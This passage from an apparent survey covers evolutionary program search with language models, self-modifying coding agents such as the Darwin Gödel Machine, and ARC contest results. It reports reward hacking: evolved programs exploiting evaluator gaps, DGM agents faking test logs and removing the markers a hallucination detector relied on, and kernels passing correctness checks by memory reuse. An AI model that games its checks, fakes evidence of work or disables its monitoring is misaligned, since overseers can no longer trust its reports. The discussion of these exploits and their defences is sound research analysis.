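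Selection then made the exploit common. A program that uses it scores nearly five times as high as any complete schedule, so the system keeps choosing it as a parent. Most harmless edits to the program score just as well. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the exploit, and over a third of all candidates got its score. Independent sampling can also produce an exploit by chance, but later samples do not copy it.

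Only two of AdaEvolve's forty runs ended with a program that scheduled just three of the 300 transactions, but anyone who kept the best program from all forty would have chosen one of those two. OpenEvolve's best program exploited the same gap in the evaluator less severely, leaving out about 45 transactions. When Oved and colleagues counted only complete schedules, AdaEvolve's advantage at equal tokens fell from 406% to 2%.

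A flaw in Cloudcast was harder to find. Its simulator calculated a plan's cost from network data the program itself supplied, so a program could deliver all the data and still report a falsely low cost. Rerunning the program gave the same false cost, and only a comparison with the real network data exposed the error. The evaluators for circle packing and the Heilbronn problem check the whole answer, and Oved and colleagues found no exploits in them.

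### Hill Sampling

Sequential sampling shows the model earlier programs without selecting the best. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept selection and removed nearly everything else, including the archive, islands and crossover. Hill Sampling asks the model for a batch of independent edits to the best program so far. The best edit replaces that program if it scores at least as well. The method is almost the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm from the second section, except that a language model makes the edits instead of random bit flips, and each step produces up to 512 offspring instead of one.

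Beck and colleagues ran the method on eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs. On circle packing, a model with 20 billion parameters reached a total of 2.635983085 after 14 batches of 512 programs, which took about four and a half hours, or 1.5 GPU-days. The best earlier published total is the same to seven decimal places, so the record is unimportant, but it is interesting that such a simple method could reach it.

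On Erdős's minimum-overlap problem, which concerns how little a function can overlap with shifted copies of its complement, Hill Sampling beat AlphaEvolve's bound in twelve hours. TTT-Discover had found a slightly better bound with a much larger model. On the problem about sums and differences of sets, Hill Sampling did no better than the alternatives and reached 96% of AlphaEvolve's score. The starting program was limited to whole numbers below 250, while the best known sets contain far larger numbers. Adding a hint about this, changing the model and giving each program more time to run raised the score to 99%.

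With equal numbers of programs, Hill Sampling clearly beat repeated edits of the original program on circle packing, which is evidence for evolution in its simplest form. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding several parents, separate populations, a preference for unusual programs and feedback on what each program printed. None of these additions gave a significant advantage, and nearly all made the results worse. This is evidence against more elaborate evolutionary methods, at least on these problems.

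The same study also tested evolution strategies, which change the model's weights instead of its programs. On circle packing, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. It worked better to set the step size to zero, so that the system tested random noise around the original weights without ever moving them. Ordinary repeated sampling, with no noise in the weights, worked better still.

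This is consistent with the good results Qiu and colleagues got from evolution strategies, because they measured a model's average success rate. Training for a high average can lead a model to produce safe answers more often, while a search benefits from a few exceptional programs even if the rest are bad. Loss of variety is probably not the whole explanation, because making the outputs more random did not help. The evidence is also fairly limited, because each problem used a different model and the main comparison had only three runs of each method.

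### Evolving a radio-network controller

Evolution had a larger advantage over independent sampling in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026). The task was to write a program that divides a radio network's capacity among five services as their signal quality changes. Four have guaranteed speeds, but there is never enough capacity to meet all four guarantees, so the program must keep choosing which to meet.

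Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the programs. Each run had 64 proposals, and each search method had ten runs. The table shows average performance on 200 new simulations, on a scale where a simple fixed rule scores 0% and a policy that always knows the current signal quality scores 100%:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 16.3% |
| Evolution from scratch | 32.1% |
| Evolution starting from the simple rule | 51.0% |
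| Rule written by an expert | 58.9% |
| Evolution starting from the expert's rule | 64.9% |

Independent sampling improved little after the first few programs, while evolution kept improving. In a simpler version of the task with two services, evolution found a program that did better than the best fixed division of capacity, but none of 144 programs written without feedback did.

This comparison gave evolution and independent sampling the same number of proposals, so evolution used more tokens. The token ratio was probably lower than in the experiments by Oved and colleagues, because each prompt contained only one earlier program and a short report on its performance. More attempts would probably not have let independent sampling catch up, since it had almost stopped improving.

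Domain knowledge was at least as important as the search method. Evolution from scratch did much worse than the expert's rule, and the best results in the table came from giving that rule to the search. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari also read one of the weaker evolved programs and noticed that it overestimated the capacity of a good channel fivefold. Correcting that number by hand, which the search had not done, raised the program's worst score across the simulations from 0.32 to 0.73.

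### Dividing a fixed number of calls

Independent sampling and evolution are two ends of a scale in Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*. With a budget of C calls to the model, a search can run T generations of N programs each, where

C = T × N

If T is 1, this is independent sampling. If T equals C, the search improves a single program one edit at a time. For values of T between 1 and C, each generation edits the best program so far, as in Hill Sampling. Xing and colleagues tried many such splits on circle packing, the Heilbronn problem and the problem of spacing 16 points evenly, mostly with open models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

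Using several generations usually helped. With 128 calls to an 8-billion-parameter model, the best split of calls across generations beat independent sampling by 0.12 on circle packing and 0.10 on the spacing problem, on a scale where 1 is the best published result. These gains are somewhat exaggerated because the best split was chosen after the results were known.

The different splits used nearly equal amounts of computation, because the FLOP per call varied by less than 15% among them. The sixfold difference found by Oved and colleagues therefore depends on the particular systems and on how one counts computation. Xing and colleagues used simple prompts and did not count repeated text that the computer could reuse.

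The best split depended on the task. For circle packing, more generations mostly helped, while the spacing problem needed a balance between generations and programs per generation. Xing and colleagues suggest that each task has one good family of algorithms, which the model generates often for some tasks and rarely for others. When the model rarely generates it, running several attempts in parallel makes the search more likely to find it before using the rest of the budget on refinement.

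This also makes single runs unreliable. With identical settings, some runs on the Heilbronn problem got stuck at poor scores and never recovered. Xing and colleagues therefore ran ten searches side by side and gave more calls to the promising ones. With the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the average Heilbronn score to 0.87, compared with 0.68 for a single long search and 0.74 for ShinkaEvolve, although the uncertainty was large. It could not make up for a weak model such as Llama 3.1, which also has 8 billion parameters and whose best average was only 0.44.

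The number of runs can change which evolutionary system looks best. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, EvoX came last of three systems on Cloudcast when each had one run and first when each had forty. In a 2026 study, Akshat Gupta and colleagues compared many harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and chooses parents, builds prompts and runs the evaluator. According to Beck and colleagues, Gupta's group found no harness that was best everywhere and recommended adjusting the choice during the search. Oved and colleagues point out that Gupta's study matched budgets but did not include independent sampling.

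*FrugalEvo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares evolutionary systems at equal dollar cost. The FrugalEvo system uses an expensive model to suggest strategies and a cheaper one to write the code. It did at least as well as four other evolutionary systems on nine of ten mathematical and computer-systems tasks. This is good evidence for splitting the work between two models, but the comparison doesn't show how well independent sampling would have done for the same money.

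### Why the results differ

Evolution had its largest advantage on the Heilbronn problem with both GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and independent sampling came last on it in the $20 comparison. Oved and colleagues attribute this to a long path of improvements, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On their other tasks, programs written from scratch were almost as good and cost much less.

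A simple calculation shows how much the length of the path matters. Suppose that a good program needs k separate improvements, and that the model gets each one right with probability 1/3. As with the 200-token program in the previous section, independent sampling must get everything right at once and needs about 3^k attempts, while evolution needs only about 3k proposals. If each proposal costs six times as much as an independent sample, the total costs, measured in independent samples, are:

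| Improvements needed | Independent sampling | Evolution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 9 | 36 |
| 3 | 27 | 54 |
| 4 | 81 | 72 |
| 6 | 729 | 108 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 180 |

Evolution needs less compute than independent sampling once a task requires four improvements, and at ten it needs less than 1/300 as much. If the model gets each improvement right with probability 0.9, evolution doesn't need less compute until the task requires 57. Better models should therefore make independent sampling sufficient for more of today's tasks, while evolution remains useful for harder ones.

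Like the earlier example, the calculation assumes that every improvement raises the score. It also assumes that the improvements are independent, but one good idea, such as calling a standard optimisation routine for circle packing, can supply most of them at once.

The radio-network task probably requires a moderately long path of edits, because a program must estimate each channel, choose which guarantees to meet and avoid changing that choice too often, and a search can improve these parts separately. The length of the path also depends on the model, since one model may write in a single attempt what another reaches only after several edits. This may be why evolution helped much more with Gemini 2.5 Flash than with GPT-5 mini on the same tasks.

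Nobody can reliably predict how many successive improvements a problem will need. Oved and colleagues found the best split between runs and iterations only by trying the whole range, and they leave open how to predict it. A sensible first step is to draw a few hundred independent samples. If the best score has stopped rising but is still well below a known target, evolution is more likely to be worth the extra compute.

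## Experiments in which coding agents rewrite their own code

Search can also be used to find better AI agents. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the ordinary code that assembles the model's input, provides tools for reading and editing files, and runs the model's commands. Since such an agent can edit code, it can edit its own scaffold, and the new version may be better at making the next edit. If this worked well enough, people would only have to design the first agent.

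### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a mathematical version of this idea, the Gödel machine, in 2003. His essay *2006* (2007) explains that its software starts with axioms describing the machine's hardware and code, whatever people know about its environment, and a formula for the utility it should maximise. A proof searcher then works through pairs of proofs and programs. The machine rewrites itself only when the searcher finds a proof that rewriting it with one of these programs would increase its utility. The rewrite can change anything, including the proof searcher.

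*Goedel Machines* proves that every such rewrite is globally optimal, within the limits of what the machine can prove. The result holds because the required proof compares making the change now with continuing to search for a better one. Like Hutter's algorithm in the second section, the machine uses proof instead of design knowledge, and it has the same weakness that somebody or something must find the proof.

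It is usually impossible to prove that a change to a current agent's code will improve it, because nobody has axioms from which to derive how a network with billions of parameters will respond. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new tool for running tests, which seems useful but may only confuse the model, depending on the model's training and the task. Later systems therefore make the change and test the result. This is far more practical, but a test on a few dozen tasks can't guarantee that a change helps in general, or that it won't make later improvements harder.

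### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. This first agent has a tool for running commands and a tool that can view or overwrite whole files. Each iteration produces one new agent:

1. The system draws a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a programmer.
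3. The parent carries out the request by editing a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten benchmark tasks, then another 50 if it can still edit code. On the harder benchmark, the best agents attempt 140 more.
5. The agent joins the archive if it still works, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The probability of choosing a parent is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + number of working children)

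An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.05. One that solves 20% and has no children gets 0.047, so the search is almost as likely to pick the weaker one. The search can therefore build on edits that only help later. In the main run, the best agent's ancestors included two that had scored below their parents.

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, which they call SWE-bench for short, consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of smaller exercises in several programming languages. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the editing and attempted the SWE-bench tasks, and OpenAI's o3-mini attempted the Polyglot tasks. After 80 iterations, the best agents had these scores, compared with versions of the system that lacked some part:

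| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On all of Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The archive mattered most. The search made almost no progress without it, since one bad edit then damages every later agent. The fourth row is the best test of self-improvement because its search still produces better agents but never uses them as editors. This version achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot. Most of the improvement therefore came from an ordinary search over scaffolds, and at most about 40% came from agents becoming better at editing themselves.

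Even that may be too generous, because the versions did not have equal budgets. A SWE-bench run of the full system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Most of the difference probably came from testing. Testing an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $350, and 51% of the full system's agents passed the first check, versus 32.5% in each cheaper version. Testing would therefore have cost about $14,000 for the full system's 41 working agents and $9,000 for the 26 in each of the others. The higher share of working agents is some evidence that the agents became better editors, but a fairer comparison would have let the cheaper versions run until they had also cost $22,000.

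### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

A high-scoring agent does not necessarily have good descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) measured how well an agent's score predicted the best result among its descendants. For DGM, the correlation was only 0.28 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot.

Their system, HGM, instead judges a parent by its whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants so far:

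estimated potential = tests passed by the clade / tests attempted by the clade

HGM rates an agent by pooling its test results with its children's. Suppose that one agent passes 30 of 60 tests and its children pass 15 of 60, while another passes 24 of 60 and its children pass 36 of 60. HGM rates the first at 37.5% and the second at 50%, so it would usually edit the second, even though the first agent's own score is higher. These ratings had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with later success.

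HGM also separates editing from testing. DGM runs a full set of tests on every working agent, whereas HGM decides after each test whether to create another agent or choose an existing one to test again. An agent that fails its first nine tasks therefore stops using the budget.

With 800 task attempts for each method, HGM's best agent solved 56.7% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks and DGM's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in CPU time is more convincing. On SWE-bench, HGM used 517 CPU-hours and DGM used 1,231. On Polyglot, HGM used 347 and DGM used 2,385. These figures exclude the computation inside the language models, which is probably most of the total computation.

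HGM is only loosely connected to the Gödel machine, which the paper says it approximates. Wang and colleagues prove that knowing an agent's true potential would be enough to make the Gödel machine's decisions, provided that proofs use no resources, every edit uses the same amount and only the final agent matters. HGM can only estimate that potential from the clade's results so far. In the paper, "human-level" means that the evolved agent matched the best officially checked agents designed by people, which is weak evidence of how it compares with a human programmer.

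### Hyperagents

DGM can't change the step in which o1 reads the logs and suggests an improvement, and people wrote the instructions for that step with coding in mind. The method also depends on agents getting better at editing themselves as they get better at their task. This is plausible when the task is programming, but practice at writing poetry would not make an agent a better programmer.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, put the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into a single program, and let the agent rewrite all of it. They ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run, on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. The median scores on new test tasks were:

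| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 0.000 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DGM, adapted to each task by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, editing part fixed | 0.000 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.000 | 0.116 |
| Existing human design | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The initial agent's score of zero on paper review exaggerates the progress, because the agent gave its answers in the wrong format and random guesses in the right format would have scored much higher. Hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but it reached about the same level without anyone adapting it, so the search replaced some human work. On Polyglot, its gains were similar to DGM's.

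Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the agents had learned to improve other agents. They took evolved hyperagents from the first two tasks, froze their editing parts and used them to develop agents for a third task, which was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 iterations, the original editing part made no progress in the median run, while the evolved ones produced much better graders. Nearly all of the benefit came from the evolved editing part rather than from the evolved way of doing the task. During the search, the agents had added features such as a lasting memory of earlier attempts and a record of which changes had helped.

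This is better evidence of improvement in the ability to improve than anything in the DGM paper, but it is not evidence that the process accelerates. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish acceleration, since the language models, the tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

In DGM and HGM, each edit responds to a single failed task, and the cause of the failure may be peculiar to that task. A more recent successor, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), adds two kinds of edit based on comparisons. In one, the agent compares its own attempts at two different tasks and looks for a common weakness. In the other, it compares its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another branch of the archive. If the other agent succeeded, the first tries to adapt whatever made the difference.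 This resembles crossover, but the agent copies a way of working rather than code.

The experiments used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, with 200 task attempts and 24 edits per run. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the initial agent solved 68.3%, HGM's agent 73.3%, and the new method's agent 78.3%. On Polyglot, they solved 50.8%, 77.9% and 93.2%, respectively. The new method's SWE-bench run took 96 hours on eight H100 chips, or 32 GPU-days, and its Polyglot run took 40 hours, or about 13 GPU-days. HGM took about as long.

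The Polyglot result is impressively large, but the paper's figures suggest that luck has a considerable effect. With only the first of the two new kinds of edit, the system scored 74.6%, lower than HGM, which has neither. Either that kind of edit does harm by itself, which would be odd because removing it from the full system also lowers the score, or results vary by several points between runs. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the expense limited them to few independent runs.

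### Whether the agents improved themselves

The language model stayed the same in all of these experiments, so the search changed only how the agent used it. Zhang and colleagues imagine agents that rewrite their own training code and train a new model, but they did not attempt this with DGM because of the compute required. AlphaEvolve came closer to improving the model it depends on when it sped up Gemini's training.

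The scaffold of DGM's best SWE-bench agent let it view part of a file, replace a short passage instead of the whole file, and make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The agent also retried if its solution was empty or changed only the tests. Designers of coding agents already used most of these techniques, and the researchers had deliberately left them out of the first agent to give the search a simple starting point. OpenHands, a human-designed agent, solved 51% of the same 200 SWE-bench tasks with the same model, compared with 50% for DGM. The search thus produced an agent that performed about as well as a human-designed one without human help, but it used a model whose training data probably contained many discussions of how to build such agents. Making several attempts also uses more compute per task, so some of the gain came from the extra compute.

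A better test is whether the new scaffold still helps when one changes the model or the tasks:

| Search and benchmark | What changed afterwards | Initial agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Model: o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| DGM, SWE-bench | Tasks: Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| DGM, Polyglot | Tasks: SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
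| DGM, Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| DGM, Polyglot | Model: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| HGM, Polyglot | Tasks: SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% |
| Mendel, Polyglot | Tasks: SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Mendel, SWE-bench | Model: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 75.0% |

Most of the gains carry over to some extent, so the searches did not just overfit to their benchmarks. But the results are much more uneven than the papers suggest. DGM's Polyglot agent gained 16.5 points with o3-mini but just over one point with either Claude model. Most of its edits probably corrected difficulties that o3-mini in particular had with the first scaffold, although Zhang and colleagues describe the result as generalising. The jump from 19% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably has a similar explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is newer than 3.5 Sonnet but did no better with the first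 scaffold, so that scaffold must have been limiting its score.

The benchmarks are narrow. The 60 SWE-bench tasks that guided DGM's choice of parents come from only two software projects, Django and Sphinx, and HGM and the Mendel Gödel Machine used the same 60. As with the scaffolds in the previous section, the highest score on so few tasks is probably partly due to luck.

SWE-bench Verified has since lost much of its standing. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Neither fault can easily explain DGM's 30-point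 gain, because the same model with the same training had scored 20% with the first scaffold. But they make the final scores a poor measure of how well an agent would program in ordinary use.

In DGM, the o1 model could also have leaked answers, because it received the hidden tests for the failed task when it suggested an improvement. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and edits by hand and found no sign of this. The gains on other benchmarks also suggest that there was no leak, but it would have been better to withhold the tests, as Liu and colleagues did.

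### Exploits by agents that can edit themselves

An agent that edits its own code may also be able to edit the code that people use to check it. This happened when Zhang and colleagues used DGM to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Some agents had written fake logs of unit tests they had never run. The fake logs then became part of the model's input, so the agents carried on as if their code had passed.

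To score agents on this, the researchers had the software insert markers wherever an agent used a tool, and compared the agent's claims with the markers. In at least one case, an agent removed the markers from its code. With no markers to check, the detector reported success, although the agent could still fake its logs. People discovered the change by reading the edits, which they could do because the archive records the code of every agent and its parent.

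In this case the agent disabled part of the evaluator, whereas the transaction-scheduling exploit in the previous section used a gap in an evaluator that stayed intact. The natural remedy is to keep both the detector and the records it relies on outside the code that agents can change. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a part of the system that the agent can't modify and that could evaluate and stop the rest. Hyperagents likewise left its evaluation outside the agents' control. This limit has little downside now, but it means people must keep designing the evaluator, however much of the agent the search takes over.

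Sakana AI, which took part in the DGM work, had an earlier and more public failure with its AI CUDA Engineer, announced in February 2025. The system uses a language model and evolutionary search to write CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's chips, but it doesn't rewrite its own code. The technology site Hackster reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) that the company claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. Outsiders who tested the kernels could not reproduce the speed-ups.

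Import AI (2025), a newsletter, recounts that a Twitter user examined some of the kernels and found that they exploited the evaluator's use of memory to avoid the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes an exploit of this kind. The evaluator first computes the right answer with trusted code and then runs the new kernel. If the kernel's output occupies the same memory as that answer, a kernel that does nothing leaves the right answer there, and the evaluator reads it as the kernel's result. Such a kernel is also extremely fast, so the search strongly favours it.

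Sakana admitted the problem within days and thanked the user who found it, main_horse, in a statement reproduced in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* (2025). The company tightened its evaluation software and said it would revise its paper. The Stanford lab also changed the tasks and tests in KernelBench, and published guidance on checking whether a claimed speed-up is physically possible. A chip can perform only a limited number of operations per second, so a kernel that appears to exceed that limit must be skipping some of the work.

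Both discoveries depended on somebody reading the winning code, which is slow and requires knowing what to look for. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of attempts at optimising kernels and other algorithms more systematically, by scoring the code on a separate set of realistic tasks that the agent never sees. If the score the agent is optimising rises while the hidden score stays flat or falls, something is wrong, even if nobody has identified the exploit.

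## Results from public contests and production use

Results on a hidden test are stronger evidence when someone other than the developers holds the test. The best-known contest of this kind uses ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. A contestant must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) that every puzzle follows a different rule and requires only basic ideas such as objects and counting.

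The puzzles suit program search because each one comes with an evaluator: the search can run a candidate program, which turns one grid into another, on the example pairs. This evaluator is incomplete, since many programs fit three examples and still fail on the new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a puzzle whose examples show water flowing downwards. The new grid also has walls that block the water, and there are no such walls in the examples. A program that ignores walls fits all the examples but gives the wrong answer on the new grid.

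### Public and hidden puzzles

The first version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-1, has 800 public puzzles and 200 hidden ones. The organisers test contest entries offline on 100 "private" puzzles. They keep the other 100 "semi-private" puzzles for systems that rely on commercial language models. These puzzles could leak because they pass through the servers of the companies that run the models.

Public scores are the least reliable, because developers can adjust a system until it does well on puzzles they can see. Chollet and colleagues treat an entry as overfitted if its public and semi-private scores differ by more than 10 points. One leading entry in 2024, which retrained a model on the examples in each puzzle, scored 62.8% on the public set and 47.5% on the semi-private one. The private set has also become less reliable, because four contests have returned about 10,000 scores on the same 100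 puzzles, and each score revealed a little about the answers.

### From enumeration to language models

A contestant called icecuber won the first contest, in 2020, with a brute-force search through combinations of hand-written grid operations. The entry solved 20% of the private puzzles, while no deep-learning entry scored above 1%.

Together, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved if any team solved it. Chollet and colleagues conclude that basic brute-force search could have scored 49% that year. This is too generous, because a single entry has only two attempts at each puzzle and can't know which team's answer to submit. By 2024, the best single brute-force entry had reached 40%. Most of the progress with this approach came from people writing better sets of operations.

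In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt used GPT-4o to write Python programs instead. His system sampled thousands of programs per puzzle, ran them on the examples and asked the model to debug the most promising ones. It scored 42% on the public puzzles and 43% on the semi-private ones, where GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly for the answers.

That was still only about as good as brute force. Chollet and colleagues describe the two approaches as having comparable compute budgets, which is hard to reconcile with their own rules. A brute-force entry in the main contest could use about $10 of computing, or 10 cents per puzzle. Systems like Greenblatt's could use up to $10,000, or $100 per semi-private puzzle if they spent it all on those.

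Chollet and colleagues also estimate that an approach like Greenblatt's would need about 100 million programs per puzzle to reach 85%, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. That is at least ten thousand times as many programs as Greenblatt used, for twice the score. The cost may be an underestimate, since even $10 million would allow only a tenth of a cent per program.

Jeremy Berman did better later that year with evolutionary search, scoring 53.6% on the semi-private set and 58.5% on the public one. His entry also predicted some answers directly, without writing a program, so program search accounts for only part of the score. In the main contest, with a thousandth of the budget, the best entry scored 55.5% on the private set by retraining a model on each puzzle's examples. The semi-private and private sets may differ in difficulty, but evolution had no obvious advantage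 over gradient descent in these results.

Berman's 2025 system evolves instructions in English rather than code. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that generates many candidates, analyses how they do on the example pairs and uses the results to refine them. English can express some rules much more briefly than Python. But a language model has to carry out the instructions, so a correct rule can score poorly because the model applied it badly.

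### A search that trains its own model

*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer, 2025) describes SOAR, a system that samples 3,000 Python programs for each puzzle and then makes 3,000 revisions, mostly to the programs that fit the examples best. SOAR then trains the language model on the results and searches again.

Nearly all of the programs are wrong, but SOAR can still use them as training examples. A program that fails its own puzzle is a correct solution to another puzzle, one whose answers are the program's outputs. A round of search on the 400 training puzzles produces 2.4 million programs, from which SOAR selects at most 50 per puzzle.

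The table shows the share of the 400 public evaluation puzzles solved by four of the five models:

| Model | One program | 6,000 independent programs | 3,000 programs, 3,000 revisions | SOAR, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 7 billion | 1.0% | 5.6% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 14 billion | 1.0% | 12.6% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 1.5% | 12.9% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
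| Mistral Large 2, 123 billion | 2.5% | 19.8% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

Revision beat independent sampling by 6 to 13 points with every model when both methods produced the same number of programs, a comparison that somewhat favours revision. Training added another 19 to 23 points. Without training, the smallest model stopped improving after about 5,200 attempts per puzzle, so a larger search budget would have helped very little.

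Combining all five trained models raised the score to 52%, using 30,000 programs per puzzle in the last round alone. This is close to Berman's result, but was measured only on public puzzles. The final rounds also trained the models on attempts at the evaluation puzzles, though without their answers.

Pourcel and colleagues also gave several commercial models one attempt to write a program for each puzzle. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 33% of the puzzles and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 38%. Both models reason before answering, and both solved more puzzles in one attempt than any of the five open models did in 6,000 attempts before SOAR's training.

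### Search inside the model

A single attempt by a reasoning model can involve a lot of search. Chollet and colleagues suggest that the model's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering, can be read as a natural-language program that it refines as it goes. In the published excerpts, models propose a rule, find that it fails on an example, and look for another. On one ARC puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro wrote 96 tokens of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote 138,000, enough text for several hundred short Python programs.

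These models are stronger partly because they have learned to search, so it is misleading to contrast search with stronger models. Their search is harder to measure from outside, because one usually knows only the number of tokens and the price, whereas one can count the programs in Greenblatt's system.

### ARC-AGI-2

In 2025 the organisers introduced ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with fewer puzzles that brute force can solve. At least two people solved every puzzle in it. The winner of that year's main contest scored 24% on the private set at 20 cents per puzzle, again mainly by retraining a model on the examples. Systems that could use commercial models did much better. These are results that the organisers had verified by February 2026:

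| System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's refinement loop | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Johan Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

The company Poetiq built software that repeatedly checks and revises Gemini's answers. The software raised Gemini's score by 23 points but made each puzzle cost 38 times as much. GPT-5.2 scored almost as well without this kind of software, at a sixteenth of Poetiq's cost per puzzle.

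Land, an independent researcher, achieved the highest score by generating up to 29 candidates per puzzle with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eleven are programs and 18 are direct answers, eight from a text version of the puzzle and ten from a picture of it. Three calls to GPT-5.2 then each select two answers based on the reasoning behind all the candidates. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system skips the rest.

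At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 test grids in the public set. The full system solved 128, compared with 120 for a simple vote among the candidates. In one case, the judges chose a correct answer that only one candidate had given, while 20 others had given one of two wrong answers. Still, most of the advantage over a single model probably came from the many varied candidates rather than from the judges.

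Land tried iterative methods and dropped them. When one call to the model wrote a hint for the next, the candidates became too similar and results on the hardest puzzles got worse. Without iteration, the method is closer to independent sampling than to evolution, although Land never compared the two with equal compute. Simple prompts also worked better than detailed instructions about how to reason.

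The public score was 76.1%, only 3 points above the semi-private score, which suggests little overfitting even though Land had tuned the system on the public puzzles. But Land measured the public score himself, both scores come from single runs, and the public run cost half as much per puzzle, at $19.69. He attributes the cost difference mainly to failed calls, which were a serious problem even in the cheaper run, where only 16% of calls to GPT-5.2 succeeded.

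The survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) suggests that Land's system did well because different models reason in complementary ways. This is possible, but GPT-5.2 produced 21 of the 29 candidates, and Land never tested the system with one of the models removed. The mixture of text, pictures and code may matter more. Of the 130 public test grids for which the system generated all 29 candidates, 15 were solved in only one of the three formats.

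Land expected better models to narrow his lead. He reported that models released since his December 2025 submission had already begun to do so at a fraction of the cost. By July 2026, general models were scoring 92.5% or higher.

External search has therefore mostly achieved, earlier and at high cost, what later models could do by themselves. The benefit has also become proportionally smaller. Search multiplied GPT-4o's score by more than eight, while Poetiq's loop multiplied Gemini 3 Pro's by about 1.7 and Land's system scored about 1.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro. This decline is partly inevitable, since a model that already scores 54% can't double its score. Search can still help people who can't train a better model get better results from the one they have.

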